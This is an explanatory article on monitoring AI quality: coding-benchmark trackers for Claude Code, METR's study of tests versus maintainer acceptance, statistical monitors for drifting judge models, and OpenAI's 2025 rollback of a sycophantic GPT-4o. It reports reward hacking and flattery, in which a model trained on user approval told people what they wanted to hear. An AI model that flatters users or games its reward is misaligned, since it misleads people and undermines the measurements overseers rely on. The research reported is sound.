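keaiapi, which publishes a similar tracker for Claude Code and Codex, treats one bad day as noise and a week below the baseline as a signal. (It also sells a service for switching between models, so it benefits when customers worry about declines.) If the rule means seven days in a row, a steady system would trigger it about once every eight months, and a lasting four-point fall would take about 33 days to trigger it. A CUSUM with the usual settings would do a little better on both counts, with a false alarm about every 15 months and a delay of about 29 days. AI Stupid Level's *claude opus 5* (2026) describes another public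 tracker that uses the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM.

### The same 50 tasks every day

All these figures are calculated as if each run were a fresh draw from a large pool of tasks. But Marginlab repeats a fixed set, and some tasks are so easy or so hard for Claude Code that the result is nearly always the same. Such tasks add almost nothing to the daily variation.

Suppose Claude Code always passes 20 of the 50 tasks, always fails 12 and has an even chance on the other 18. Its average is 29 passes, or 58%. Only the 18 uncertain tasks can vary, so the standard error of the daily score is √(18 × 0.25) = 2.1 tasks, or 4.2 points, instead of 7.0. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of passing task i, then:

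variance of a run = p(1 − p) − variance of pᵢ across tasks

In this example, the chance of the 13.7-point threshold producing a false alarm in a month would be about 4% instead of 79%. The margin for comparing two sets of 655 runs would shrink from 5.3 points to 3.2, and the January fall would become significant, even with an estimated baseline. How far this applies to the real tracker depends on how consistent its tasks are, which would be clear from the results for each task.

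A significant fall on these 50 tasks could still be weak evidence of a decline on other programming work. If two tasks went from always passing to always failing and the other 48 stayed the same, the score would fall by four points. As an estimate of the change across programming tasks in general, that fall would have a margin of error of about 5.4 points. Marginlab could reduce that margin only by adding tasks, not by repeating the test.

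Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, made a similar criticism in the frontpage thread. He recommended 300 tasks and five to ten runs of the whole set each day. That would cut the daily margin to about two points by the simple formula, but it would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day at Marginlab's estimated API cost per run. Marginlab put the cost of its own 50 daily runs at $100 to $150 at API prices, though it was using a $200-a-month subscription.

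Press also said that overloaded servers could account for some of the variation. Other commenters replied that a user who gets worse code at busy times would want the tracker to record that. Both positions make sense, because the effects of server load make it harder to tell whether Anthropic has replaced the model but matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the product. One test a day is badly suited to either purpose. Several users believed that Claude got worse during the American daytime, which a tracker that runs at the same hour every day can't check. Anthropic has said that it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

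### No alarm in March and April

On 6 April 2026, the tracker gave no warning even though Claude Code still had two confirmed faults, the lowered default effort and the bug that erased Claude's reasoning. That day, StanAngeloff complained in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* of a noticeable decline in Claude's work, but added that the tracker's status was "Nominal".

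The tracker was unlikely to catch the bug, which appeared only after an hour of idle time. The change in effort is a better test of the tracker because it applied to anyone who used the default setting. If its effect was as slight as Anthropic expected, say a two-point drop in the tracker's pass rate, the drop measured over four weeks would exceed the 2.3-point threshold only about 40% of the time, even with a perfectly known baseline. The tracker's "nominal" status therefore did not rule out a real decline.

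The tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of times Claude uses a tool. These could have been more informative, because a model that thinks less should produce fewer tokens even on tasks it still passes. A fall in tokens wouldn't prove that quality had dropped, but it would give users a reason to check whether a setting had changed.

The instruction to keep answers short lasted four days in mid-April. The tracker makes 200 runs in four days, which gives a margin of error of 6.8 points, more than twice the 3% drop that Anthropic measured. The instruction also arrived with Opus 4.7, so under its policy of moving to the best model, Marginlab would have had no earlier results for that model to compare with.

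A commenter replying to StanAngeloff suspected that Anthropic might recognise the benchmark and give it full effort, much as some internet providers are said to speed up a connection when a customer opens a speed test. The commenter offered no evidence, though an outside tracker that uses well-known tasks can't rule this out. The small sample and the nature of the faults are enough to explain why the tracker raised no alarm.

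### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

Code that passes the automatic tests may still not be good enough for a project to accept. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of this gap using SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the automatic tests.

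The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this disagreement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks, but maintainers would have accepted their work on only about 21%. METR puts the gap at 35 points, or 24 after the adjustment. METR calculated its margins of error as if the 68% acceptance rate for human changes were exact, the same shortcut that made Marginlab's alert look more certain than it was. With only 47 human changes, the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted gap could be between roughly 18 and 30 points, which is still large.

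Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem, despite passing the tests. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

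METR's results suggest that the 24-point gap changes from one model to the next, which makes a trendline of pass rates less reliable. If the gap were constant, the line would still rise and fall with quality. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its work. Many of its extra passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better. A chart of pass rates would have shown most of the improvement at Opus 4, while maintainers would have seen most of it at Sonnet 4.5.

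With only 95 tasks, those comparisons between individual models are rough. The evidence that the gap is widening is also weak. Across all five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which hadn't led the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The gap may also be different on SWE-Bench Pro, which the maintainers didn't review.

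### When a benchmark ages

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, developers turned to the newer test because the best models were nearing the limit of SWE-bench Verified. A test near its limit can also miss small declines. A score of 95% has plenty of room to fall, but a model that has become slightly worse can still pass the tasks it used to pass easily.

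A standard model from educational testing makes the problem clearer. Let a be the system's ability and d the difficulty of a task:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If all tasks are equally difficult, a small loss of ability Δ lowers the pass rate p by about p(1 − p) × Δ. A loss of 0.2 lowers a 58% pass rate by about five points, but a 95% pass rate by only about one. Random variation is also smaller at 95%, but not by enough to compensate, so detecting the same loss takes about five times as many runs as at 58%. A tracker that keeps the same 50 tasks a day will therefore become less sensitive as Anthropic releases better models.

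Public tasks can also end up in training data. Scale Labs, which created SWE-Bench Pro, took its 731 public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. It hopes the licences will legally deter AI developers from training on the code, but they can't prevent it. The benchmark also has 276 tasks drawn from 18 companies' private software. Running secret tasks like these through Claude Code, as a tracker like Marginlab's would, sends them to Anthropic, so keeping them out of future training depends on how the company handles that data.

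Training on the tasks wouldn't create a false trend while Anthropic served the same model, because its weights wouldn't change, but it could cause a misleading jump in scores when a new model arrived. A model that had memorised the solutions might also keep passing after a fault had damaged its ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

SWE-Bench Pro is now ageing as well. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes the whole SWE-bench family as being replaced by harder tests, including DeepSWE, in which agents add features that need more code. A tracker that changes benchmarks has to restart its trend line or find out how scores on the two tests compare. Marginlab could run both for a month, which would double its costs. With 1,500 runs of each test, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be about 3.5 points by the simple formula, almost as large as the fall that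 triggered the January alert.

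## Judge models that change while they score

Marginlab can grade Claude Code automatically because each task comes with tests that check the result. Nobody can write such a test for a helpful answer or a good summary, so many companies use a judge model instead. They give the judge the output and a marking guide, and it returns scores for qualities such as correctness and clarity. A dashboard then plots the average. Some teams also use the scores to trigger actions. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system that automatically suspends a model when its score drops below a threshold.

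The judge is often a hosted model too, so its provider can change it without notice. If the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the product may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A company that guesses wrong will either roll back a product that was working or dismiss a real regression.

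Recording the judge's version helps. *ROSE* (2026), a measure for software that turns questions into database queries, tags every score with the judge model and its release month. It replaces the judge only if a new one agrees better with expert labels on all four of its statistics. But a model can change while its name stays the same, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that customers can't rule out a hidden change if the API returns no fingerprint (a code that identifies the configuration). Without one, they have to test the judge itself.

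### A cheap judge corrected by a strong one

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to detect whether the product got worse or the judge changed. A cheap judge scores every output, and a strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random sample. The first half of the method assumes that the strong judge is always right and uses it to correct the cheap one.

Let m be the cheap judge's score, y the strong judge's score and π the chance that the strong judge scores a given output. In its simplest form, the correction is:

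corrected score = m + (y − m) / π, if the strong judge scored the output

corrected score = m, if it did not

Suppose the cheap judge gives 0.8 to outputs that deserve 0.5, and the strong judge scores a 30% sample of them (π = 0.3). The corrected score is 0.8 − 0.3/π = −0.2 for the sampled outputs and 0.8 for the rest. The average is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as if the strong judge had scored everything. Dividing each correction by π makes it also count for the outputs the strong judge skipped. The method works however biased the cheap judge is, but an accurate cheap judge needs smaller corrections, so the average is less noisy. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) proves that a continuous test can use such corrected predictions and still keep its limit on false alarms.

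Li's monitor runs a separate test for every combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative-writing answers. Six topics and five qualities make 30 tests, each checking whether the average score has dropped more than 0.05 below its normal level. Li simulated a mild decline in only the helpfulness of creative writing. Tests that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs. At the same sampling rate, separate tests detected it in nearly three-quarters of runs.

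### A bet against "nothing has changed"

Each test is an e-process, the kind of running measure that Farran recommends in place of daily significance tests. It works like a gambler who bets, output after output, that quality has fallen. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each new score changes it:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (q − x))

In this formula, q is the normal average score, x is the new score and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose λ before seeing x and keep it small enough that wealth can't become negative. If the normal average is 0.80 and the highest possible score is 1, λ can be at most 5.

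As long as quality hasn't changed, x averages 0.80, so the multiplier averages exactly 1 and the game is fair. If quality has fallen, the game favours the gambler and wealth tends to grow. In this short run, λ is 2 and the scores average only 0.60:

| Output | Score | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.15 |
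| 5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.87 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.42 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.67 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 12.14 |

A team that accepts a 10% chance of ever getting a false alarm sets the threshold at 1/0.10 = 10, so this run raises an alarm at the eighth output. The 10% limit comes from Ville's inequality, published in 1939. If many gamblers each start with 1, play a fair game and quit on reaching 10, their average wealth can't rise above 1. Nobody's wealth can be negative, so if more than one in ten of them reached 10, the average would be above 1. At most one in ten can therefore get there, however long they play. A CUSUM, by contrast, will always raise a false alarm eventually.

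A false alarm is more likely with thirty tests than with one, so Li raises each test's threshold from 10 to 300. The chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is then at most 30 × 1/300, or 10%.

Li's monitor sets the size of each bet by dividing the average shortfall in past scores by the average squared shortfall. For the eight scores above, that gives 0.20/0.06, or about 3.3. While scores stay normal, the bet is near zero, so the gambler loses little.

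### An anchor set and a three-way verdict

These tests would also raise an alarm if the strong judge became stricter. Li therefore adds an anchor set of 200 outputs that people have already graded. After every fifth output from the live product, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human score.

If a judge has always scored 0.05 above people, for example, the monitor takes that gap as its baseline. A second group of e-processes tests for changes in the gap, with one test for a rise and one for a fall for each quality. Updates to the product can't change old outputs or the grades people gave them, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge.

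The two groups of tests together produce one of three verdicts:

- "None" means that neither group has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchors have raised an alarm, either before the product tests or within a set number of outputs after them. Li calls this allowance the guard window.
- "System" means that the product tests have raised an alarm and the guard window has passed without one from the anchors.

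The guard window is needed because a stricter judge lowers the scores of both anchors and live outputs, and either group's alarm can come first. In one simulated run, the judge became stricter at output 300. The anchors raised an alarm at output 735 and the product tests at 1,098, so the verdict was correctly "judge". If the product tests had raised their alarm at 400, a guard window of 300 outputs would have closed at 700, before the anchors' alarm, and the verdict would wrongly have been "system".

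### Results on two datasets

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, all graded by people. The cheap judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the strong one was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li collected the judges' scores once, then simulated 60 streams of 1,200 outputs for each condition, with any change starting at output 300.

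One change replaced the strong judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mostly gave slightly higher scores. Li made this switch but describes it as a silent version change. The other change kept the original model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve top marks for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. On most qualities, this lowered the HelpSteer2 scores by 0.04 to 0.15 and the TL;DR scores by 0.10 to 0.23.

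Li also applied two older methods to the anchor gaps. The first, a rolling z-test, compared the recent average gap with its baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. The second was Page-Hinkley, the relative of the CUSUM that AI Stupid Level uses. Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams.

| Dataset | Method | False alarms in unchanged streams | Version change detected | Strict prompt detected |
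|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| HelpSteer2 | Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| HelpSteer2 | Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| TL;DR | E-process | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| TL;DR | Rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Page-Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% |

Li calls the rolling z-test the industry's default but gives no evidence of how common it is. Page-Hinkley is the fairer comparison because it, too, kept false alarms below 10%. It missed most of the version changes.

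Elsewhere Li reports that the monitor detected the version change in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and never blamed the product. The 97% in the table seems to count only alarms that came after the change, so in two of the 60 streams a false alarm probably came before it. The absence of wrong "system" verdicts is also less impressive than it sounds, because the product tests look only for falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. A more lenient judge's higher scores could instead hide a real decline on the trendline.

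The strict prompt is a better test of the verdicts because it makes a healthy product look worse. Li ran 120 HelpSteer2 streams with it. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the monitor attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 91 of them. With a window of 300, it did so in 110 of the HelpSteer2 streams and in all 120 TL;DR streams.

However, in half of those 120 streams the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those cases, reasoning that nobody should trust a product alarm from a judge that has changed. This is statistically reasonable, but a manager who reads "judge" as "the product is fine" would have missed a real regression in 53 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams that had one. After a "judge" verdict, the team should check the product another way.

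Too few anchors can make matters worse. In a further test, Li lowered the strong judge's scores by about 0.25 and used 50 anchors, re-scored after every 20 outputs. The product tests raised an alarm first, and the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams in which only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors re-scored after every fifth output, it made this error in none of them. With the smaller anchor set, the monitor also detected the real version change only 7% of the time.

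The monitor was less reliable at identifying declines in the product itself. When the strong judge scored a 30% sample of outputs, the monitor correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams. Sampling more outputs helps but costs more. This table covers the decline in creative-writing answers and excludes the cost of any anchors. In the first two rows, the sampling rate starts low and rises as wealth approaches the threshold.

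| Share of outputs the strong judge scores | Declines detected | Median delay, in outputs | Cost relative to using the strong judge on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, rising with the evidence | 5% | 750 | 0.21 |
| 10%, rising with the evidence | 47% | 706 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 50% | about 660 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 72% | about 585 | 0.43 |
| All | 98% | 327 | 1.00 |

Re-scoring an anchor after every fifth output adds 0.20, which brings Li's main set-up to about 0.64 of the cost of using the strong judge on everything. At Li's prices, that is $1.00 per thousand outputs instead of $1.56. The longer guard window raises the fraction to about 0.70 on HelpSteer2. These figures exclude the cost of paying people to grade the anchors. For a product with modest traffic, using the strong judge on everything may be worth the extra 50 cents or so per thousand outputs.

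### Changes that an average gap can miss

Li's anchors measure the average gap between the judge's scores and people's, but a judge can get much worse without changing that average. Suppose people grade half the anchors 0.9 and half 0.5, and the judge agrees with them. If a new version of the judge gives everything 0.7, the average gap is still zero, but the scores no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

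In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so only the final score had stopped working. The same version scored code reviews normally.

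Mistral's average also rose, so an anchor set might well have revealed the change. But subtracting the average difference would have left a judge that could hardly rank the proposals. When the researchers selected the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed with the new version. Much of that was noise, since scoring the proposals twice with an unchanged version also changed the selection. The new version added about 14 percentage points.

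A small average difference between two judge models can hide large changes in both directions. Google's Gemma 4 was on average only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, which could have been chance, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The change may even have been an improvement, because Gemma 4 separated sound anchors from flawed ones far better. A trendline that switched from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would still have mixed two different scales.

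The right response therefore depends on what changed:

| What changed | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The general level of the scores | Scores move together and keep roughly the same order | Recalibrate |
| The order of the outputs | Rankings differ by more than when one version scores twice | Re-score old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| The ability to distinguish outputs | Most outputs get the same score, or good and bad ones score alike | Don't use the new judge |

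Zhang and Yang propose checking for all three with about 200 judge calls on a small anchor set before a new judge goes into use. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two further pairs of models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the check indicated a need for recalibration, and a larger test supported the diagnosis. But the anchors underestimated the change. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the wider set of proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overestimated the change, at 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the wider set. An anchor set that doesn't resemble the product's real outputs can show that a judge has changed but still give a poor estimate of how far to adjust the trendline.

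Newer judges aren't always stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't help much either, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that taking five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy on a hard set of comparisons from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

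### When the cases change and the judge does not

A judge's agreement with people can also fall because it receives different outputs to score. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) showed this in *PromptOps*, using online shop conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. In each stream of 500 chatbot turns, the researchers periodically rewrote the judge's prompt to fit the human ratings so far. In some streams, they also abruptly changed the mix of ratings after turn 214.

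In one set-up, a small GPT-5.4 judge was off by an average of 0.38 points just before the change and 0.67 just after it, although its model and prompt stayed the same. By the study's figures, the error of the original, untuned prompt fell from about 0.83 to 0.62 over the same period, so the new cases weren't harder in general. The most likely explanation is that the tuning had fitted the judge too closely to the old cases. Judges that developers train rather than just prompt have a similar weakness. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on the answers of strong models became less accurate on the answers of weaker ones.

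Li's anchors can't detect this problem, because the same judge gives the old outputs the same scores each time. If the judge scored new cases too low, the product tests would raise an alarm and the verdict would be "system", even though the product was working as before. A "system" verdict means only that something other than the judge's scoring of the anchors has changed.

Further tuning reduced the error in Kleinkop and colleagues' example to 0.48 by the end of the stream. With a similar tuning method, retuning as soon as recent errors grew gave an average error of 0.47 over the whole stream, compared with 0.53 for retuning on a fixed schedule. But the experiment supplied a human rating for every turn immediately, which would be impractical for any real product, and the researchers ran each condition only a few times.

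The practical alternative is to have people grade a fresh sample regularly. Netflix does this for the judges that check its recommendation explanations, short messages that tell viewers why they might like a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a five-week test on tens of millions of members, in which the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Each week at least three people graded about 300 of them, with extra weight on newer titles, and the majority decided the correct label. The team then required that:

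judge's agreement ≥ raters' average agreement − 2 × standard deviation among the raters

Suppose three raters match the majority on 95%, 90% and 85% of the explanations. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must reach 80%, which is two standard deviations below the average. If the raters' scores are more spread out, at 98%, 90% and 82%, the threshold drops to 74%. Kong and colleagues let the threshold move so that a week of difficult cases doesn't count against the judge. But careless raters would lower it in the same way, and a standard deviation based on three people is very rough.

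The judges stayed above the threshold every week, so the test can't show how quickly the system would catch a real decline. With a sample this small, the system would probably miss a modest decline. If 100 of the 300 explanations were bad and the judge normally caught 90% of them, the measured catch rate would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Human graders also found faults that the agreement scores missed. Some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. Others met every criterion and still read oddly. When faults recur, Netflix rewrites the grading guidelines and retunes the judges to match. This improves the judges, but new scores can't be compared directly with older ones, which follow the old standard, and any anchor set would need new human grades.

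Fresh grades can also tell a team whether an old calibration still works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, first use a small set of trusted labels to learn what quality each judge score corresponds to. For each new system or period they then collect a few more labels and test whether:

average of (trusted label − calibrated judge score) = 0

If the calibrated scores average 0.70 but people rate the same outputs 0.62 on average, the difference is −0.08, and the team should recalibrate or stop reporting the score as a measure of quality. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 prompts, the test correctly rejected the calibration for a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, where the difference was −0.31. In the same experiment, the 95% confidence intervals for raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, because they allowed for chance but not for the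 judge's bias. With calibration and a suitable correction, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method estimates human opinion.

Fixed anchors and fresh human grades work best together. If the judge's scores on the old anchors move away from the human grades, the judge has changed. If the judge still agrees with people on the anchors but no longer does on recent outputs, the cases have probably changed. If people give comparable new outputs lower grades, the product has got worse. This last comparison works even when the judge and product change at the same time, a case Li's rule doesn't resolve.

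### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if the game is fair while nothing important changes. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor of this family on real data. The monitor tracked the errors of a program that continuously corrected forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, no more than about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised an alarm if the assumptions held, but all 135 did.

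The monitor assumed that its scores were exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely. Real forecasting errors come in runs, because an event such as a storm can spoil several forecasts in a row. Overlap between the forecasts made this worse, since each covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with its neighbour. When the researchers gave the monitor artificial scores in random order, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. When they ran the whole correcting program on artificial data without any drift, it raised alarms in all 60, so the program's own adjustments were enough to break the assumption. Some alarms on the real data may have reflected genuine changes, but the results on artificial data show that such changes aren't the full explanation.

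The alarms also did damage, because each one made the program adapt more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this increased one forecasting model's error about twelvefold. With the two other models, all six runs went out of control. A rule that automatically suspends a chatbot after every alarm could also do harm by taking a working product offline.

Li's product tests face the same risk. Similar live questions also tend to arrive together, for instance when students ask about the same exam or thousands of customers report the same outage. A few days of unusually hard questions could look like a decline. Li's simulated streams drew outputs at random, so their low false-alarm rate isn't good evidence of what the rate would be on live traffic.

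The anchors are safer because the monitor picks them at random from a fixed set. But Li's simulation reused stored scores, and a real judge may score the same text slightly differently each time. A baseline from a single round of scoring would then be slightly off, and an e-process that runs long enough could flag that error as a change. Scoring the anchors several times at the start or ignoring very small shifts would reduce the problem.

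Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms can also slow detection. In 10,000 simulated streams, Farran's e-process raised false alarms in 3.8% and took an average of 77 observations to detect an abrupt change. ADWIN, an older method, took 27 and raised false alarms in only 0.9%, although it doesn't guarantee that limit for longer streams. Page-Hinkley at its default settings raised a false alarm in 99.6%. Li's better-calibrated version missed most of the real version changes, so the settings can matter as much as the method. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims a false-alarm guarantee also run the monitor on data without known changes and publish how often it raised an alarm.

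## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and its goblin metaphors in 2026

ChatGPT's users also give OpenAI free grades by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI added these grades to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and released a version that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. A year later, OpenAI explained a smaller oddity, its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins. In both cases, training had rewarded something that the company's main metrics didn't measure.

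### How the flattering version passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model update. Offline evaluations test the model with prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on its personality. Experts chat with it at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". Other tests check for safety problems. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it.

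For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the A/B tests had a clear winner, which employees called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

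OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

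The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an exchange in which a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reports that on Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

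The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding. If a team had used GG's behaviour as the baseline, its chart would have shown a full recovery.

### How thumbs became a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

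A simplified formula shows how this can happen:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × predicted approval

Suppose an honest answer about the cereal café scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When w is 0.2, the honest answer has the higher combined reward, 0.74 to 0.66. When w is 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The two are equal when w is one-third, and above that, training pushes the model towards flattery.

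Now suppose two changes each have the same effect as adding 0.1 to w. Either change alone raises it from 0.2 to 0.3, and the honest answer still wins. Both together raise it to 0.4, and the honest answer no longer wins. Testing the changes one at a time would have missed the problem. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

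Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, and that person has pride at stake in the café answer, unlike a stranger grading it.

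Lambert attributes ChatGPT's flattery to a training and evaluation error, though some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had done it on purpose. People who lead this kind of training at several companies had told him that they weren't thinking about user retention at all. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important metric for ChatGPT's product team. Both accounts can be true, because a company can pick the version with the best retention even if the engineers who trained it weren't aiming for that.

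### Why approval was a poor check

The A/B test repeated the mistake in the reward. Roughly speaking:

approval = usefulness + appeal of flattery + chance

Training a model on user approval can raise approval by making answers more useful or more flattering, and an A/B test that measures approval can't distinguish the two. Suppose an update makes answers more flattering but slightly less useful, and the thumbs-up rate rises from 70% to 74%. With 100,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 points, so the four-point rise is 20 standard errors. More ratings would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show that the rise came from flattery.

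The other A/B measures had the same weakness. People may prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison and return the next day for more. Goodhart's law would have applied even if OpenAI had left thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of the reward, because the company was choosing among several versions partly by what users liked. Using approval for both training and selection made the problem worse.

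The expert testers' opinions were more independent, but it's hard to say how much weight OpenAI should have given them at the time. Lambert notes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. If testers had felt uneasy about most earlier updates that turned out well, their unease about HH would have meant little. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had been right, and GPT-4o received only five major updates in its first year, too few for a reliable track record.

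The A/B test may have correctly measured what most users liked. Complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, and Lambert wonders whether HH was a better assistant for most tasks and bad only for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI doesn't say whether the thumbs-up rate fell after the launch. If it didn't, a chart of approval over time would have shown no decline while OpenAI was withdrawing HH.

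### Effects that come after the rating

A user clicks thumbs-up soon after reading an answer, before acting on it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

A study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 suggests that even this may not be enough. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave 11 AI models real requests for personal advice. Human respondents had told the person asking for advice that he or she was in the right 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked once with a flattering AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure,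 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other participants. Yet those who talked with the flattering AI trusted it more and wanted to use it again.

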